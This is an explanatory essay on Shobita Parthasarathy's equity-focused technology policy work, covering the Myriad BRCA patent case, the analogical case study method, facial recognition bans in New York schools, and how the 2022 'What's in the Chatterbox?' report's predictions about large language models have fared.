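# Shobita Parthasarathy on equity, anticipatory governance and large language models

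## Who is Shobita Parthasarathy, and why put equity at the centre of technology policy?

Shobita Parthasarathy is a professor of public policy and of women's and gender studies at the University of Michigan. She co-founded and directs the Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP) at the university's Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy. She studies who gains and who loses from new technology, and how governments decide what to fund, patent and regulate. Her early research was on genetic testing, and she has since written on patents, COVID-19 tests, sanitation and menstruation in India, and artificial intelligence.

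She earned her first degree, in biology, from the University of Chicago. Her master's and doctorate, from Cornell, are in science and technology studies (STS), according to CCMNT Speakers' *Shobita Parthasarathy*, a speakers' bureau biography. STS is the study of the historical, social and political sides of science and technology. Its international association, the Society for Social Studies of Science, elected her president-elect in 2026. She began a year in that post in October and will start a two-year term as president in 2027, according to Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy named president-elect of Society for Social Studies of Science* (2026). She also writes a column for the journal *Science* and has sat on a National Academies committee on science communication since July 2025.

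She directs STPP's Technology Assessment Project (TAP). Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform policy. TAP's version is part of anticipatory governance, the effort to think through those effects early enough to shape a technology's design, use and regulation. TAP's researchers base their analysis on the history of similar technologies. They have published reports on facial recognition in schools and on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to process and generate language.

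Equity here means a fair distribution of a technology's benefits and harms, and of the power to make decisions about it, especially for groups that have had little of that power. Affordable access alone does not make a technology equitable, since a hospital can give patients a free device without anyone having checked that it works on them.

### Two books and a pair of genes

Parthasarathy's first book, *Building Genetic Medicine* (2007), compares how the United States and Britain developed genetic testing for breast and ovarian cancer. The two countries built different services from the same science. An American company sold its test to consumers and claimed the sole right to do so, while European scientists and health officials disputed that claim and kept testing through their public health systems.

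*Patent Politics* (2017), which won the American Sociological Association's Robert K. Merton Award, examines why Americans and Europeans fight so differently over patents on life forms. Parthasarathy (2021) summarises the contrast in *Health innovation policy for the people*. The American founders assumed that what was good for inventors was good for the public, so US officials came to treat patents as a technical and legal question of whether something is new and an invention. European governments have long refused some patents on grounds of morality, public policy or health. The public can also challenge patents more easily in Europe, through "opposition" proceedings, and the European Patent Office has held town hall meetings about its work.

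Both books discuss the BRCA genes. Women with harmful mutations in BRCA1 or BRCA2 have a higher risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and some choose preventive surgery based on a test result. In the 1990s, after years in an international search for the genes, the US company Myriad Genetics announced that it had identified both. It applied for patents and began selling a test for about $2,500.

Because the patents covered the genes themselves, a rival laboratory could not get round them by inventing a different test. From 1996, Haig Kazazian and Arupa Ganguly, two geneticists at the University of Pennsylvania, screened about 500 women a year with their own method at a lower price. Myriad sent warning letters and sued the university in 1998, and the screening stopped. Yale's laboratory gave up testing after a similar letter around December 2000. Lisbeth Ceriani, a patient with cancer in both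 breasts, could not get tested because Myriad would not accept her state insurance and she could not pay the full price. These details come from the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Rule 56.1 Statement of Material Facts* (2009), one side's account in a lawsuit, though it rests on named people's declarations.

The monopoly also hid a fault in Myriad's standard test, which missed large deletions and rearrangements in the genes. French researchers found the problem. Parthasarathy notes that American researchers were badly placed to do so because Myriad had halted similar research in the United States. The plaintiffs cited a 2006 study of people from high-risk families who had received negative results from Myriad, which found that 12% of them carried such a defect. No regulator had caught the fault, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed the test as a "homebrew" outside its jurisdiction.

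In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Myriad Genetics on behalf of doctors, scientists and patients. Contreras (2021) counts fifteen challenged claims across seven patents, and describes the suit as an attack on gene patenting as a whole. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2013 that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA. It did not bar patents on DNA that a laboratory synthesises without the gene's non-coding stretches. The ACLU's Sandra Park reported in *Myriad Genetics' Latest Attempt to Maintain Its Monopoly on Our Genes Rejected* that the company's next effort to keep competitors out had failed. Ten years after the ruling, Myriad applauded the innovation that had followed, in a statement that the ACLU of Florida quotes.

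The Court's decision did not affect the data Myriad had gathered while its patents lasted. Many people carry BRCA variants whose meaning nobody knows, and laboratories work out that meaning by pooling cases. An open database existed for this purpose, but in 2009 the ACLU told the court that Myriad did not share its results there. The ACLU also said that members of minority groups were disproportionately likely to receive uncertain results. As the only seller, Myriad had added to a private store of cases with every test it ran. After 2013 a competitor could lawfully read the same genes and still lack the records needed to interpret a rare finding.

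The first book's influence on the ruling is less clear than some biographies suggest. CCMNT Speakers credits it with influencing the Supreme Court case, while Women's Media Center's *Shobita Parthasarathy* uses the milder wording that its findings "helped to inform" the case. The court file supports something close to the milder version. The plaintiffs named Parthasarathy, then an assistant professor, as an expert on the history of human genetic testing and research. They cited her declaration on Myriad's legal battles with a competitor, the competitor's lower price, and the government's one-third share of the funding for the discovery of BRCA1. Her research was therefore before the trial court in 2009, but the filing is not evidence that it influenced any of the justices four years later.

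### From growth to equity

Parthasarathy built a general argument from cases like this one in her 2021 paper and two later essays. She criticizes the belief that research benefits the public more or less automatically, and traces it to Vannevar Bush, who ran US research during the Second World War. In 1945 Bush advised the government to fund basic science, let scientists pick the projects through peer review, and rely on industry and patents to carry the results to the public. Congress extended this approach in 1980 with the Bayh-Dole Act, which confirmed that universities could own patents on federally funded work.

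By its own measures the doctrine has done well. The US patent office issued about 62,000 patents in 1980 and 352,066 in 2020, and between 1970 and 2009 public money contributed directly to the discovery of 153 drugs and vaccines. Parthasarathy accepts this, and in Boston Review's *Can Innovation Serve the Public Good* (2023) she also accepts the growth and the jobs. But she objects that these figures count output and leave out who receives it. Parthasarathy (2022), in *Innovation as a Force for Equity*, gives the example of hepatitis C drugs that work very well but cost $84,000 to $95,000 for twelve weeks. Another example is Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that researchers developed with federal grants and that sells for over $129,000 a year in the United States, far more than in other rich countries. Bayh-Dole gives the government a "march-in" right to license such a product to other makers.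 Campaigners asked the Department of Defense to use it for Xtandi, but the department refused, saying the drug was widely available. When Parthasarathy wrote, no agency had ever used the right.

She also cites the gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest 1% of Americans, which is 14.6 years for men and 10.1 for women. This is weaker evidence because, as she acknowledges, the gap has many causes. The drug prices support her point more directly because patent policy helps to set them.

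A product can also succeed in the market without working for everyone who needs it. The pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the way light passes through tissue, which skin tone affects. During the COVID-19 pandemic, physicians found that the dominant device overstated oxygen levels in Black patients, some of whom may have put off going to hospital as a result. Parthasarathy's accounts of this history differ. In the 2022 essay, she wrote that the flaw became clear only in the pandemic. In the Boston Review essay a year later, she wrote that physicians had already published doubts in the 1990s and 2000s, and that the manufacturers mostly did not respond. The later version strengthens her case because it means that people knew about the flaw and nothing obliged anyone to act.

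She attributes such failures to the narrow group of people who make the decisions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, awards its large, career-making grants less often to Black scientists than to white scientists with similar training and records. This is partly because Black applicants more often propose work on topics like socioeconomic conditions and health disparities, while the most successful proposals concern topics like cartilage and neurons. Asthma research is similarly skewed. Many of the triggers are in the air of poor neighbourhoods, but most of the money goes to research on genetic and biological mechanisms, which might lead to products that companies can sell.

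"Technical expertise does not equal social wisdom," she wrote in the Boston Review, and she wants decisions about technology to draw on two other kinds of knowledge as well. The first comes from the people a technology is for. Researchers working on a phone app to encourage exercise interviewed Black residents and learned that many had no safe place to exercise outdoors, a problem no app could fix. In Flint, Michigan, after lead contaminated the city's water, residents set up a centre that must approve all research done in the city. The second comes from social scientists and historians, who know how comparable technologies turned out.

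Her proposals follow from this. Funding agencies would require an equity impact assessment with each grant application. In the 2021 paper Parthasarathy lists four things for applicants to report:

- whether the design itself reinforces disadvantage;
- whether people will be able to get and afford the result;
- whether the researchers consulted the communities affected, and whether that changed anything;
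- what similar technologies did to inequality in the past.

The patent office would open its public advisory committee to citizens and health equity scholars. At the time, the committee's members all came from patent law and the technology industry. The office could also grant narrower patents in some fields, and outside experts and citizens could begin examining an invention as soon as its patent application became public. The government would use its march-in rights and would sometimes pay inventors a prize instead of granting them a patent.

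She is less hopeful about regulators. The FDA judges medical devices on safety and efficacy, and she thinks better rules are politically hard to win, so she focuses heavily on the earlier stages. Even so, in a column for *Science* she presented the French risk assessment agency ANSES as a model for weighing cumulative harms to marginalised groups, according to the Ford School's *Parthasarathy proposes people-first technology regulation* (2026).

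### Objections

All this could slow innovation. Bates (2016), in a blog review of a book on resistance to new technology, argued that people tolerate disruption because they expect innovation to keep raising living standards, and doubted that "inclusive" policies could do much to sustain that support. A year of assessments could also keep a good drug from patients for a year. Parthasarathy's best answer is that the present system causes delays too. Myriad stopped laboratories that wanted to run a better test. In a survey that the ACLU submitted to the court, 53% of laboratory directors had decided against developing a test because of a gene patent or licence. A week after the 2013 ruling, Perkel, writing in *The Scientist*, described it as a win even for the wider biotech industry. This answers the objection reasonably well for patents but not for assessments, and the 2022 essay never estimates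 how much time and money the assessments would take.

A second complaint is that "equity" is too vague to score. The four criteria partly answer this, and Parthasarathy published a fuller guide for technologists and citizens, STS Infrastructures' *Exploratory Framework for Equity in Innovation* (2023). Other scholars have looked for things to count or observe. *The Inequalities of Innovation*, a law article, proposes tracking the number of first-time innovators and the gaps between groups. Breznitz, Gingrich and Zehavi, in *Innovation and equity*, break the subject down into practices such as who owns a technology and how firms deploy it. Counting inventors is easy enough, but it would not have revealed the problem with the oximeter. The four criteria specify what an applicant must report, but not how a reviewer should rank a project that promises cheap access and consulted no one.

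When breast cancer advocates pressed Congress to set aside money for research on environmental causes, NIH officials feared political interference in "peer-review scientific integrity". Parthasarathy answers that the existing priorities have biases too, and that patients have sat on breast cancer review panels since the 1990s with the approval of their scientific colleagues. Both points seem right. Still, if officials can weigh grants by social value, every administration can apply its own idea of it. In *Recent Media Features*, Parthasarathy points readers to a Bloomberg article on the White House budget office's efforts to increase political review of research grants, and to the risks for science and public trust. Her own scheme does differ, since patients, residents and scholars would judge grants instead of political appointees, but the 2022 essay contains no safeguard to protect such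 panels from a hostile government.

The sociologist Daniel Lee Kleinman was sympathetic to the plan but thought it would be hard to carry out. In *Innovating for Equity* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), he wrote that elite control had been part of the American system from the start, and that experiments like those Parthasarathy recommends had rarely got beyond pilots. He saw one hopeful sign, a new White House division responsible for fair access to the benefits of science.

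### The federal retreat since 2025

That opening closed in January 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their equity programmes and equity-related grants. The agencies Parthasarathy had addressed could no longer adopt a compulsory equity assessment. In July 2026 the White House science office called for moving billions of dollars from academic research to technology and AI companies. In the Ford School's *Parthasarathy comments on new White House science report* (2026), she responded by citing a survey in which most adults did not trust AI companies to develop and use AI responsibly. She added that "we have not adequately centered social needs, social priorities", so she holds scientific institutions partly to blame for their weak position.

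She has also defended programmes like her own. In summer 2025 she published "STEM-in-society programs deserve institutional support", and on her election in 2026 she described the humanities and social sciences as "under attack at universities across the world". She was still directing STPP in late 2026. The past funders she lists for her research include the National Science Foundation and two that do not depend on the US government, the Sloan Foundation and Britain's Wellcome Trust.

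## How can the history of past technologies help anticipate the effects of new ones?

TAP's researchers think the consequences of a new technology are easier to foresee than officials often claim. Officials give unpredictability and rapid change as reasons they cannot regulate new technologies well. *Cameras in the Classroom* (Galligan, Rosenfeld et al., 2020), which Parthasarathy co-wrote, set out a way to foresee these consequences that TAP now calls the analogical case study (ACS) method. A team studies how similar technologies developed, whom they harmed, who objected and how governments responded, and uses that history to anticipate what the new one will do.

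The method depends on two lessons from science and technology studies. First, technologies take on the priorities of the society that produces them. In America's private, competitive health care system, for example, inventors tend to pursue technical novelty, sometimes at the expense of usefulness to patients. Second, people repeatedly raise similar objections. Fear of government surveillance led campaigners to seek extra protection for biological samples collected for science, and to oppose demands for visa applicants' social media passwords. An earlier dispute can therefore indicate whom a new technology will affect, what they will fear and which remedies might work.

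STS scholars have documented many such patterns, but TAP's researchers say it is a hypothesis that the next technology will follow them.

### How a team does it

*What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky et al., 2022), TAP's report on LLMs, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Parthasarathy is again among its seven authors. The project began in May 2021 with training in the history and sociology of technology for a team of faculty, staff, students and a postdoctoral fellow. The team read speculative fiction by N. K. Jemisin to stimulate their creativity, then reviewed what scholars and journalists had written about the likely effects of LLMs. They found little, almost all of it by journalists and by researchers who worked on language software themselves. Team members also used primary sources to learn how the models worked, where they came from and who paid for them.

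Next the team brainstormed two types of past cases. Type 1 cases function like LLMs in that they process large amounts of data, often to make predictions. Type 2 cases resemble LLMs in their expected implications, such as racial bias or heavy energy use. Cases could come from any field or period. The team looked at traffic lights, for instance, because the lights took over traffic management from police officers, and LLMs might similarly unsettle professional expertise.

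Team members studied the cases, presented them to one another and discussed their implications for LLMs. They then drew up another list of cases and repeated the process, stopping when they were confident they had found all the implications they could anticipate. After studying dozens of cases, they had identified six broad implications, three about building LLMs and three about using them.

### The spirometer

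The team chose one of those cases, the spirometer, to study bias. This medical device measures how much air a person breathes in and out. Doctors use it to diagnose asthma and emphysema and to find the cause of breathlessness. The patient breathes into a tube, and software compares the result with a normal value, which it sets lower for Black patients.

This lower standard goes back to slavery. White slaveholders used early spirometers and found that enslaved Black people had lower lung function than free white people. They took this as proof of natural inferiority and ignored the effects of extreme labour and abuse. The assumption passed into printed tables of normal values and then into spirometer software.

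As a result, a Black patient has to be sicker than a white one before the test looks abnormal, and treatment or insurance cover can depend on the result. In 1999, employees of an insulation manufacturer claimed disability payments for lung disease caused by asbestos. To limit what it paid, the company required Black workers to show worse lung function than white workers. Most health workers who operate spirometers do not know where the standard came from and regard the result as objective.

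Okerlund and colleagues then imagine an LLM-based app that summarises medical publications and recommends care. If the publications rely on racist assumptions or ignore some groups of patients, the app's advice will be wrong for the patients they misrepresent or leave out. Because the model is opaque and its answers look objective, Okerlund and colleagues expect that few people will notice the errors and that the harm will fall on individual patients. They expect the same in criminal justice, housing and education.

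The comparison between the spirometer and LLMs is strong in one respect, because an LLM's corpus can include the papers that contain the racial adjustment. It is weaker in another, because the spirometer's adjustment is a fixed rule that a committee can find and remove, while an LLM has no such rule to delete. An LLM is also trained on work by scholars who criticized the adjustment, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. The history is therefore a good reason to test medical LLMs for racial bias, but it cannot show how often the bias will appear or how hard it will be to correct.

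The authors also wrote in 2022 that years of published criticism had not changed diagnosis. The following year, the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, recommended race-neutral reference values.

### Cameras in schools

TAP first used the method on facial recognition in schools. The software finds a face in a camera image, converts its measurements into a set of numbers and searches a database for a match. Schools were buying it mainly for security, to alert staff when a stranger or someone on a watchlist came in, but it could also take attendance or charge for lunch. Galligan and colleagues studied eleven past cases, including devices, police practices and a court ruling, and used them to identify five effects they expected facial recognition to have in schools.

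They expected the cameras to worsen racism in school discipline, as stop-and-frisk had in policing. In New York City in the late 1990s, Black and Latino people made up 49.3% of the population and 83.6% of police stops, yet stops of Black and Latino people led to arrest less often than stops of white people. Airport searches and the use of police officers in schools showed similar racial disparities. Metal detectors, which are more common in schools where most students are Black or Latino, made students feel less safe even after researchers accounted for the level of violence.

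The authors also expected surveillance to become normal. British schools installed closed-circuit television (CCTV) for security, and staff then used it to catch truancy and smoking. Similarly, schools began fingerprinting children in the 1980s in case they were kidnapped, and British schools now use fingerprints for lunch payments and library books.

Their third expectation, that schools would narrow their idea of an acceptable student, also rests partly on CCTV. British pupils told researchers that camera operators were suspicious of anyone in a hoodie. The expectation also draws on Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which uses fingerprints and iris scans that many manual labourers and leprosy patients cannot provide. In the state of Jharkhand, a fifth of households went without their rations because of Aadhaar, more than five times the failure rate of the earlier system. By analogy,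 a pupil whose face the software cannot read might be unable to buy lunch.

The authors thought companies would turn pupils' data into a product. Vigilant Solutions, which sells licence-plate readers, found the data so valuable that it began giving the cameras away. They also expected families to have little legal protection. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's supreme court held that a leukaemia patient did not own the cells from which his doctor had developed a patented cell line. Biobanks, which store biological samples for research, at least ask donors for consent, but that is hard to do with a camera that scans everyone who walks past.

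Finally, they expected schools to rely on inaccurate results. Judges in two US states barred evidence from more than 30,000 breathalyser tests in a single year because police had not maintained or calibrated the machines properly. Nine of thirteen police departments that used crime-prediction software had trained it on data from periods when they were under sanction for illegal practices.

The authors could cite direct measurements of accuracy by race. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers. The software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The authors also cite an error rate of no more than 0.8% for white men, and a study in which Amazon's software mistook darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time. Both figures are for guessing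 a person's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a record, so they are weak evidence of how often a school camera would confuse two pupils.

Parthasarathy and her co-authors wrote that perfect accuracy could make the cameras "even more damaging", because most of the harms they describe come from watching children closely and punishing what the cameras show. They recommended a ban in schools. As a fallback, they proposed a national moratorium of about five years while an advisory committee worked out rules. They asked any school that went ahead to delete pupils' data every year and never to use the system to police behaviour.

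### The New York ban

New York did ban the technology in schools, after a dispute that began before TAP's report. The Lockport school district, near Niagara Falls, had installed 300 cameras to compare faces with a list of people barred from school property. Officials there wanted guards to respond quickly to disgruntled employees, sex offenders or certain weapons, according to Newsday (2023). The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had campaigned against such systems alongside parents and students since 2018, and in 2020 it sued the state education department for approving Lockport's system. The suit became moot when Governor Andrew Cuomo signed a moratorium (Foss, 2023, *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*). Even then, the NYCLU found evidence that officials were approving grants for facial recognition.

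Under the moratorium, the education commissioner could not allow any biometric system until the state's technology office had held public hearings and reported on twelve topics. One topic, listed in the law's text in the New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, was whether false matches affect some races more than others. The office reported in August 2023 that the risks of facial recognition in schools "may outweigh the benefits". The office was less categorical than TAP. Campus Safety's *New York Lifts Ban on Most Biometrics in Schools* quotes it as seeing "likely lower risks for administrative uses", which individual schools would need to evaluate.

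The commissioner, Betty Rosa, went further in an order of 27 September 2023, which bars every school in the state from buying or using facial recognition until a later order replaces it. Her three main reasons were potentially higher rates of false matches for groups including people of colour, women and children; the possibility of use without parental consent; and a lack of real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence (New York State Education Department, 2023). She let schools decide for themselves about fingerprint readers and other biometrics.

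STPP presents the ban as an impact of its work. Its project page, the University of Michigan's *Facial Recognition in Schools*, reports that the technology office cited *Cameras in the Classroom* for the finding that facial recognition would normalise constant surveillance, as CCTV had in Britain. The citation is evidence that officials knew the argument and thought it worth repeating, but the evidence that TAP helped cause the ban is weak. The moratorium bill was already waiting for the governor's signature when TAP's report came out. Rosa's order names no study and does not give the normalising of surveillance as a reason. STPP's page also credits the ban to the state legislature, but the commissioner issued it.

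The civil liberties campaign is a more obvious cause, and the industry blamed it. In *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023), the Security Industry Association complained of "intense pressure" from the group and pointed out that the technology office had not recommended a prohibition. The association's Jake Parker told Foss that demographic gaps in accuracy were "mostly a solved problem". If Parker is right, Rosa's first reason is much weaker. TAP's argument from CCTV would still hold, since it does not depend on the software making mistakes.

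The moratorium law was still on the books in January 2026, according to FindLaw's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*. Elsewhere the technology is spreading. A world map in Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* (November 2026) includes school entrances in Texas, hidden cameras in Serbia and face-scan attendance tied to free meals in the Indian state of Karnataka. Schools also use the software to monitor lunch queues and gauge pupils' engagement. These uses go well beyond security, roughly as TAP expected, and the Karnataka scheme closely resembles the Aadhaar precedent. But these examples cannot show how many schools bought cameras for safety and then used them for other purposes, or whether any child has missed a meal because of the scheme.

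Many schools ask parents for consent before using invasive technologies, but Privacy International's *Consent in Schools* (December 2026) questions whether consent is enough to justify them. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that members of Congress have revived a bill to require explicit authorisation for federal biometric systems, but the bill does not deal specifically with schools.

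### Anticipation and prediction

ACS is one of several methods of anticipatory governance. In scenario planning, participants imagine several futures for a technology and work out how they would respond to each. Some social scientists work with researchers in the laboratory and prompt them to think about the consequences of their choices. Others organise panels in which members of the public deliberate about a technology.

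ACS has an advantage over these methods because outsiders can do it without a company's permission and readers can check its cases against the historical record. Laboratory work can change a design directly but requires access, which LLM developers were reluctant to give in 2022. Public panels give the people affected a voice. ACS falls short of TAP's own ideals here because university staff and students choose the cases and draw the conclusions. Galligan and colleagues propose a national committee that would include teachers, parents and high school students, but it would meet after the analysis was finished.

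David Guston, a political scientist who helped develop the idea of anticipatory governance, insists on distinguishing anticipation from prediction. He defines anticipation as building the capacity to respond to a range of possible futures, which a society can do without knowing which one will arrive. Both TAP reports quote Guston and a co-author, Daniel Sarewitz, in support of learning from past innovations. Yet Okerlund and colleagues define ACS in their glossary as a method for "predicting the impact of emerging technologies", and often write that LLMs "will" have some effect.

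A prediction is wrong if the harm it describes never arrives, but an exercise in anticipation can still succeed, since people may have prevented the harm. New York State banned facial recognition in schools, so there is no evidence from them on whether TAP was right about the technology. That is a fair defence of a warning, but authors who write that something "will" happen are making a prediction, and readers can reasonably check it.

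### Weak points

All eleven cases in *Cameras in the Classroom* show something going wrong. The definition of a Type 2 case encourages this. If a team picks the spirometer because it expects racial bias, it will find racial bias, and the conclusion partly repeats the assumption. A fairer selection would also include technologies that caused similar alarm and turned out well.

TAP's researchers could reply that companies already advertise the benefits, and that a study meant to find risks need not list them. In the LLM report, they also expected some benefits. For example, some disabled and elderly people could gain privacy if an app did things for which they now depend on human assistants. This is a good defence of ACS as a way to find risks worth checking, but it does not justify confidence that those risks will materialise.

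The method also doesn't estimate probabilities, so an official who reads the LLM report can't tell from it which of the six implications is most likely. Such estimates would be hard to justify from a few dozen hand-picked cases, but a team could at least record how many comparable cases turned out differently.

It is harder to know when an analogy no longer applies, and TAP has criteria only for choosing cases, not for dropping them. CCTV did little to reduce crime in British schools, partly because nobody watched the screens all the time. Facial recognition can raise an alarm by itself, so it may not fail in the same way. But schools also drifted from using CCTV for security to using it for discipline, and that would probably happen with facial recognition too, because it came from what staff wanted to do with the footage. To judge whether an outcome will recur, a team has to ask what caused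 it and whether that cause is still present. TAP's best protection against a misleading analogy is that it uses many different cases. Metal detectors, school police and airport searches all burdened the same groups, so the conclusion about racism does not depend on any one comparison.

Some features of a new technology have no precedent. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write snippets of computer code, although its developers had not intended this and smaller models trained in the same way could not do it. Studying traffic lights and spirometers would not have revealed this ability. Okerlund and colleagues report the example and acknowledge that some future uses would be difficult or impossible to predict. The team's stopping rule does not solve the problem, because people can run out of ideas long before they have identified every possible effect.

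The best reply is that ACS is mainly a method for anticipating what people and institutions will do, and their habits change more slowly than software. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, Boeing blamed the pilots, much as carmakers in the 1950s had blamed reckless drivers. An AI company could likewise blame its users for a fault that no earlier technology had.

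## What did the 2022 report predict about large language models, and how have its predictions fared?

TAP published *What's in the Chatterbox?* on 27 April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The main example of an LLM was GPT-3, which few members of the public had tried, and Okerlund and colleagues knew of no law specific to such models. Their forecasts about companies, schools and workplaces have held up fairly well. They were less accurate about what the technology could do and how its users would behave.

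### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The team built on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". By Gebru's account, Google tried to stop her releasing the paper without major revisions and fired her when she refused. It later fired Mitchell too. In talk slides with the same title, Bender (2022) credited Mitchell under her real name, along with three collaborators whom the paper does not list as authors.

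Bender and colleagues objected to the race for ever larger models. Training uses a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change, such as residents of the Maldives, are unlikely to get a model in their own language. Text from the web over-represents young people and rich countries, and developers were collecting more of it than anyone could document. Bender and colleagues also disputed that the models understand language. They called an LLM a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

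TAP's researchers accepted these criticisms but thought the environmental harm would extend well beyond climate change. They also examined subjects that Bender and colleagues had mostly not addressed, such as how companies would win acceptance for LLMs and what would happen to skilled work.

### Data centres and their neighbours

Okerlund and colleagues expected developers of the data centres that run LLMs to look for the cheapest land and push out the people living there. They cited the US federal highway programme as a precedent. Planners sent new roads through areas they considered blighted, mostly Black and immigrant neighbourhoods, and in the early 1960s this displaced about 32,400 families a year.

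Residents who stayed would face higher electricity prices, scarcer water and fumes from backup diesel generators. One medium-sized data centre needed 360,000 gallons of water a day, roughly 2.6% of what Ann Arbor uses. In the small town of Quincy, Washington, Microsoft and Yahoo together used 41.8 million watts, compared with 9.5 million for all the homes and small businesses. Microsoft began wasting electricity to pressure the local utility, which it thought was too slow in building a substation.

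Electricity demand has grown much as the 2022 report predicted. An advocacy group estimates that data centres could account for well over half of all new power demand in Michigan within five years, according to WDET's *Will massive data centers create large rate increase for Michigan customers?* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Report* (2026) adds that household bills were already rising. News From The States quotes a more relaxed view, that higher bills are a risk but unlikely in Michigan.

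STPP has since published research on the local effects of data centres. Nguyen and Green (2025), in *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town?*, urged states that offer tax breaks to require energy audits and renewable power. Sherry (2025), in *Community Implications of Data Center Development and Tax Incentives*, warned that people often overlook what the tax breaks do to local communities. Both papers come from Parthasarathy's programme, so they are not an independent test of the forecast. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan, which is not part of STPP, considers noise the most concerning harm and thinks local permits can control it. TAP's chapter on data centres does not mention noise.

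Marginalised communities have borne these burdens in some places and not in others. Elon Musk's company xAI put a large data centre with its own gas turbines near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Memphis. But the biggest cluster of data centres in the United States is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the country's richest counties. The comparison with highways is also loose, because a road into a city has to go through somebody's neighbourhood, while a data centre can be built in a field. The prediction has partly come true for pollution and costs, but displacement has come nowhere near the scale of the 1960s.

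The 2022 report was mostly wrong that local objections would carry little weight. It predicted that governments would class data centres as critical infrastructure and treat protest as a crime. In Louisiana in 2018, officers had used a law of that kind to arrest three people who were observing and challenging a pipeline's construction from a canoe and a kayak. Michigan exempted large data centres from sales and use taxes in December 2024, but residents and local governments then resisted several proposals. *U of M Researcher Warns Michigan is Moving Too Fast* (Rajkovic and Richardson, 2025) reports that a few hundred people filled a school auditorium in Howell to hear about the harms. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Objectors also lose some disputes.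 After Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone land for a data centre that OpenAI is to use, the developer sued and the township settled.

### Consent and personal information

The team used cases from genetics to think about training data. Someone who takes a DNA test also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to it, which is how investigators found the Golden State Killer. The Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave DNA for diabetes research, and other scientists then used it to study mental illness and the tribe's origins. The tribe sued and won a settlement. Some geneticists responded to problems like these by asking whole groups, as well as individuals, for consent.

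The same difficulty arises with text, because people who write online about their families disclose facts about others, and a model could combine scattered details into a profile of one person. Okerlund and colleagues concluded that individual consent no longer works for such data, a conclusion that still seems right.

The report also predicted that people would become reluctant to share personal information, as some had after data breaches. That looks wrong, since more than a billion people now use AI and many confide in it. When the companion service Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general had reason to object only because users had shared so much in those chats.

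There was already reason for doubt in 2022. The report cites a 2019 survey in which 79% of American adults worried about how companies used their data, yet Americans had kept using those companies' services. Its prediction that some people would find an app more private than a human assistant was sounder, since such users confide in the machine even though the company behind it receives what they say.

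### How LLMs became normal, and who makes them

Okerlund and colleagues expected LLM developers to win people over by letting customers decide what the product was for, as carmakers had done with American farmers. Farmers at first hated the car because it frightened livestock, and many called it the "devil wagon". Then some used its engine to shell corn and shear sheep, and manufacturers began to advertise it as a source of power. Okerlund and colleagues also expected developers to stress humanitarian uses and to get LLMs into trusted institutions quickly.

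This is one of the report's most accurate predictions. *Building a Blueprint for Better LLMs*, from MIDAS, a data science institute at the University of Michigan, describes the models' move from "niche tools into essential infrastructure", a change that took decades for the car.

The forecast that a few large companies would control development has also come true. Outside researchers had estimated that training GPT-3 could cost $4.6 million, and even the volunteers at EleutherAI, who built an open alternative, relied on donated computing power. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The report's list of major developers did not include Anthropic, so its forecast was right about the structure of the market but did not identify all its future leaders.

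Models that anyone can download have brought more competition than the 2022 report predicted. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led this group in December. Such models are some months behind the best closed ones. They loosen the leading companies' control over how models are used, but only a well-funded company can build one.

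### Inequality and translation

Another case study, besides the spirometer, was a computer program that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score reports of possible child abuse. The program draws on public records, so a family that asks the county for childcare or therapy gets a higher risk score, while a richer family pays for these services privately and adds nothing to the records. A high score makes a home visit more likely. The visit can lead to a child's removal or a parent's arrest, which then counts in the program as confirmation that the score was right.

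Okerlund and colleagues feared similar loops if LLMs screened people for benefits, loans or insurance. The mechanism is plausible, and developers had already found that GPT-3 associated Islam with violence. But the prediction that LLMs would widen inequality across society remains untested. To test it, researchers would need to compare who received services before and after agencies adopted the models.

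Their predictions about translation were more specific, and largely wrong. They expected LLMs to translate poorly, perhaps even between English and Chinese, because the corpora were mostly English. They thought scientists would try LLMs for translation and give up. Kocmi and colleagues (2024), who ran a leading machine translation contest, found LLMs among the best systems for most of the language pairs they tested, though they added in their subtitle that machine translation is "not solved yet."

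The mistake was to assume that a model's skill in a language depends almost entirely on how much of that language is in its corpus, because models carry over some of what they learn from one language to another. Bender and colleagues mention an early sign of this, a multilingual model that beat single-language models at several tasks in four languages with little digitised text. They also note that over 90% of the world's languages had little or no support from language technology, and the pessimism was more reasonable for those languages.

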